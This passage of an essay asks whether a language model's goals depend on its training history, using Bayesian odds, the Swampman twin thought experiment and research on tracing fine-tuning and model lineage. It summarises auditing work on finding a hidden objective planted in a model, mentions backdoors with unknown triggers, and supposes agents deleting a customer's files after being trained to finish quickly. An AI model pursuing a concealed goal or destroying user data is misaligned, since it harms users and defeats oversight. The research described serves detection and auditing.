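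Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal by finding the documents about the flaws. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find the goal. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data alone helped. Marks and colleagues also warn that the invented documents may have made the task unrealistically easy.

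They count a model as having a goal, or "objective", if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including some that were not part of its training. The objective need not be the one its developers trained it for. The definition doesn't require any particular training history, so the teams used the training data only as evidence of what the model's objective was.

### Odds of ten to one

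We can calculate how much a training record should change someone's mind. Call an agent a coin-seeker if it would go to the coin wherever the coin was, and an edge-seeker if it would run to the end of the level regardless. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents, half of each type. Training with randomly placed coins produced 50% of its coin-seekers but only 5% of its edge-seekers:

| | Coins placed at random in training | Other training | Total |
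|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seekers | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Edge-seekers | 25 | 475 | 500 |

An engineer picks an agent at random. At first the odds that it is a coin-seeker are even. Then she learns that it trained with randomly placed coins, and Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × (0.50 / 0.05) = 1 × 10 = 10 to 1,

which is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. The table gives the same answer, since 250 of the 275 agents with this history are coin-seekers.

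Now suppose she finds a file of randomly generated weights that exactly match her agent's. The two networks would make the same moves on every level, so the probability that the second one is a coin-seeker is also 0.91. The trained network's history is evidence about both, much as a doctor can learn one identical twin's blood type by testing the other.

The second file's random origin doesn't reduce the 0.91. If the generator is equally likely to produce any file, its chance of matching the agent's weights was the same whichever type the agent was, so the match doesn't change the odds.

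The result would be different if someone had designed the second network, which is possible for some tasks because language models can now write working networks without training them. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes 34 networks that language models rebuilt this way. When the researchers changed the task data and reran the code that wrote the weights, the weights stayed the same, so they hadn't come from the data. If a programmer trying to write a coin-seeker produced a file that matched the engineer's agent, the match would raise the probability above 0.91.

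Both sides can accept these numbers, because "coin-seeker" is defined by behaviour. They disagree about whether being a coin-seeker amounts to having the coin as a goal. On the historical view, the random file has no goals, no matter how likely it is to go to the coin.

### How much a record is worth

Some parts of a training record provide no evidence. Both reward rules in the coin pair produced the same weights, so an engineer who knows how those runs were set up shouldn't change her prediction when she learns which rule an agent was trained with. She should still consider where the coins were during training.

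Even the right part of a record can be hard to interpret. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they instead placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Somebody who knew only that the cheese had moved around during training might have wrongly guessed that the agent had learned to seek the cheese.

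In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training record fits a preference for yellow things and a preference for lines equally well, so it took a test to find out which the agent had learned.

Test results can quickly outweigh evidence from a training record. Suppose the engineer starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the agent is a coin-seeker, and the agent then runs past the coin on nine of ten new levels. With the probabilities from the earlier example, this result is about 43 million times as likely for an edge-seeker as for a coin-seeker, so the odds are now about 4.3 million to 1 that the agent is an edge-seeker. Training records are therefore most useful where tests are hard to design, as they are for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

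### Traces of training

Researchers can also work backwards from a network to its history. One method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* uses the order of a network's units. If two networks started from separate random weights, similar units would be in the same places only by chance. But a fine-tuned network's units start in the same places as the original's. The test measures how close the two sets of weights are, then shuffles one network's units 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the real order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffled ones, the *p*-value is 0.01, meaning unrelated networks would produce such a result about once in 100 tries.

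Related tests, which can give much smaller *p*-values, still linked a model called Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an unrelated model. The tests detect whether two networks started from the same weights, so they treat a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, and do the same for two networks that learned from the same data but started from different random weights.

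Other methods are meant to recover what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the first few tokens of random web text to models from before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in their internal activity. One model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. When they translated its average difference into words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

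An AI agent with access to these differences worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models. Without them, the best agent did so for only 39% of the models, despite being able to send ten times as many messages. But the traces seem to come from very narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and when they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents generally failed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour inside a model depends strongly on the training method.

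*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of each kind of text went into fine-tuning a model. The method blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning in 15 proportions. At each blend, it measures how strongly examples of each kind would push the weights towards their final values. The average error was about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small models, whereas guessing equal shares gave an error of about 15. The blends worked better than weights saved during the real training run. But the method requires the original model and samples of every kind of text that might have been used.

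Training can leave very specific traces in a model's weights. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), a language model generated training data that repeatedly featured the same fictional person. The researchers recovered this character from the output probabilities of the model trained on that data. The order of the training data can also leave a trace. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this trace to test whether another model, or a piece of text, derives from a developer's own model.

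An unselected twin would pass all these tests just as the trained model would. The twin of the cat-loving model would also produce "cat" and "kitty", although it never trained on numbers. Similarly, if lightning created an exact replica of an old tree, the replica would have rings for winters it never lived through. Strictly speaking, these rings wouldn't be traces, because a trace must come from what it is a trace of.

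An investigator who concluded that the twin had been trained would be wrong but reasonable, since chance almost never produces such weights. She would still correctly predict that it would talk about cats. Her mistake would matter only if she wanted to know why the weights had their values. Trott argues in *How a model got its weights* that a science of language models needs such explanations, partly because an explanation of a training process can apply to every model it produces. A trained model's weights might have their values because it was trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, while the twin's weights have the same values by coincidence.

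### What a model says about its past

Suppose we ask a chatbot how it learned to write politely, and it answers, "People rated my answers during training." Its unselected twin gives the same answer. Only the trained chatbot's answer is true, but we couldn't discover this by interviewing them, because they would answer every question alike. Swampman is in the twin's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he has at most "pseudo-memories" of Davidson's life, and that he is wrong if he thinks he is sitting in his own house.

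This difference doesn't favour the historical view of goals, because the truth of a statement about the past depends on the past, whatever determines the speaker's goals. On the current-structure view, both chatbots might have the goal of telling the truth about themselves, with only one achieving it this time. A historical theorist might deny that the twin has said anything false, since a system without goals or thoughts may not be making a statement. But if its words get their meaning from generations of human speakers, as Grindrod argues, the sentence can still be false.

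Whether the sentence is true also depends on what "my" refers to. If it refers to the weights or the model, the trained chatbot's statement is true. But Chalmers thinks we talk to something tied to a particular conversation, and no one rated this conversation's answers during training. If "my" refers to that, even the trained chatbot's statement is false.

A model can say something true about its origins without remembering them. Developers can train it to name the company that made it, or include the name in its instructions, and they could just as easily supply a false one. Similarly, a child who knows her date of birth doesn't remember being born, but is repeating what someone told her. We would check the date against her birth certificate, and a chatbot's claim about its maker against its training records.

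### Who answers for it

Suppose two companies run software agents with identical weights, and both agents delete a customer's files. The first company trained its agent to finish jobs quickly and ignored warnings that it was destroying data. The second company took every reasonable precaution and trained its agent on different data, but ended up with the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. The agents did the same thing, but the first company deserves more blame. If the second agent were an unselected twin, nobody would be to blame for its training, although whoever decided to run it might still be responsible.

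We can make these judgements without deciding whether either agent has goals. A carmaker can be responsible for faulty brakes even though brakes don't want anything. But the judgements do require knowing where a model came from, and for public models that information is often unreliable. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that developers who share a model online can choose whether to state which model it came from, and that the sharing sites have no way to check. A buyer may want to know whether a contractor started from the agreed model, and an owner may want to enforce a licence that covers later versions. Both need to know which model came first, and similarity between the models isn't enough to establish that.

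Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and later versions tend to inherit the increase. Their method uses this pattern to infer which model came first. If one model assigns a higher probability to a set of legal questions and answers than another does, it is more likely to be the descendant. In tests on 25 small family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, compared with at most about 17% for random guessing.

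This method cannot work on an identical pair, because both networks assign the same probability to every example. Thudi and colleagues argued that learning is a fact about a process, and the same is true of descent. To show which network came first, someone would need evidence from outside the networks, such as a dated upload or a signed training log.
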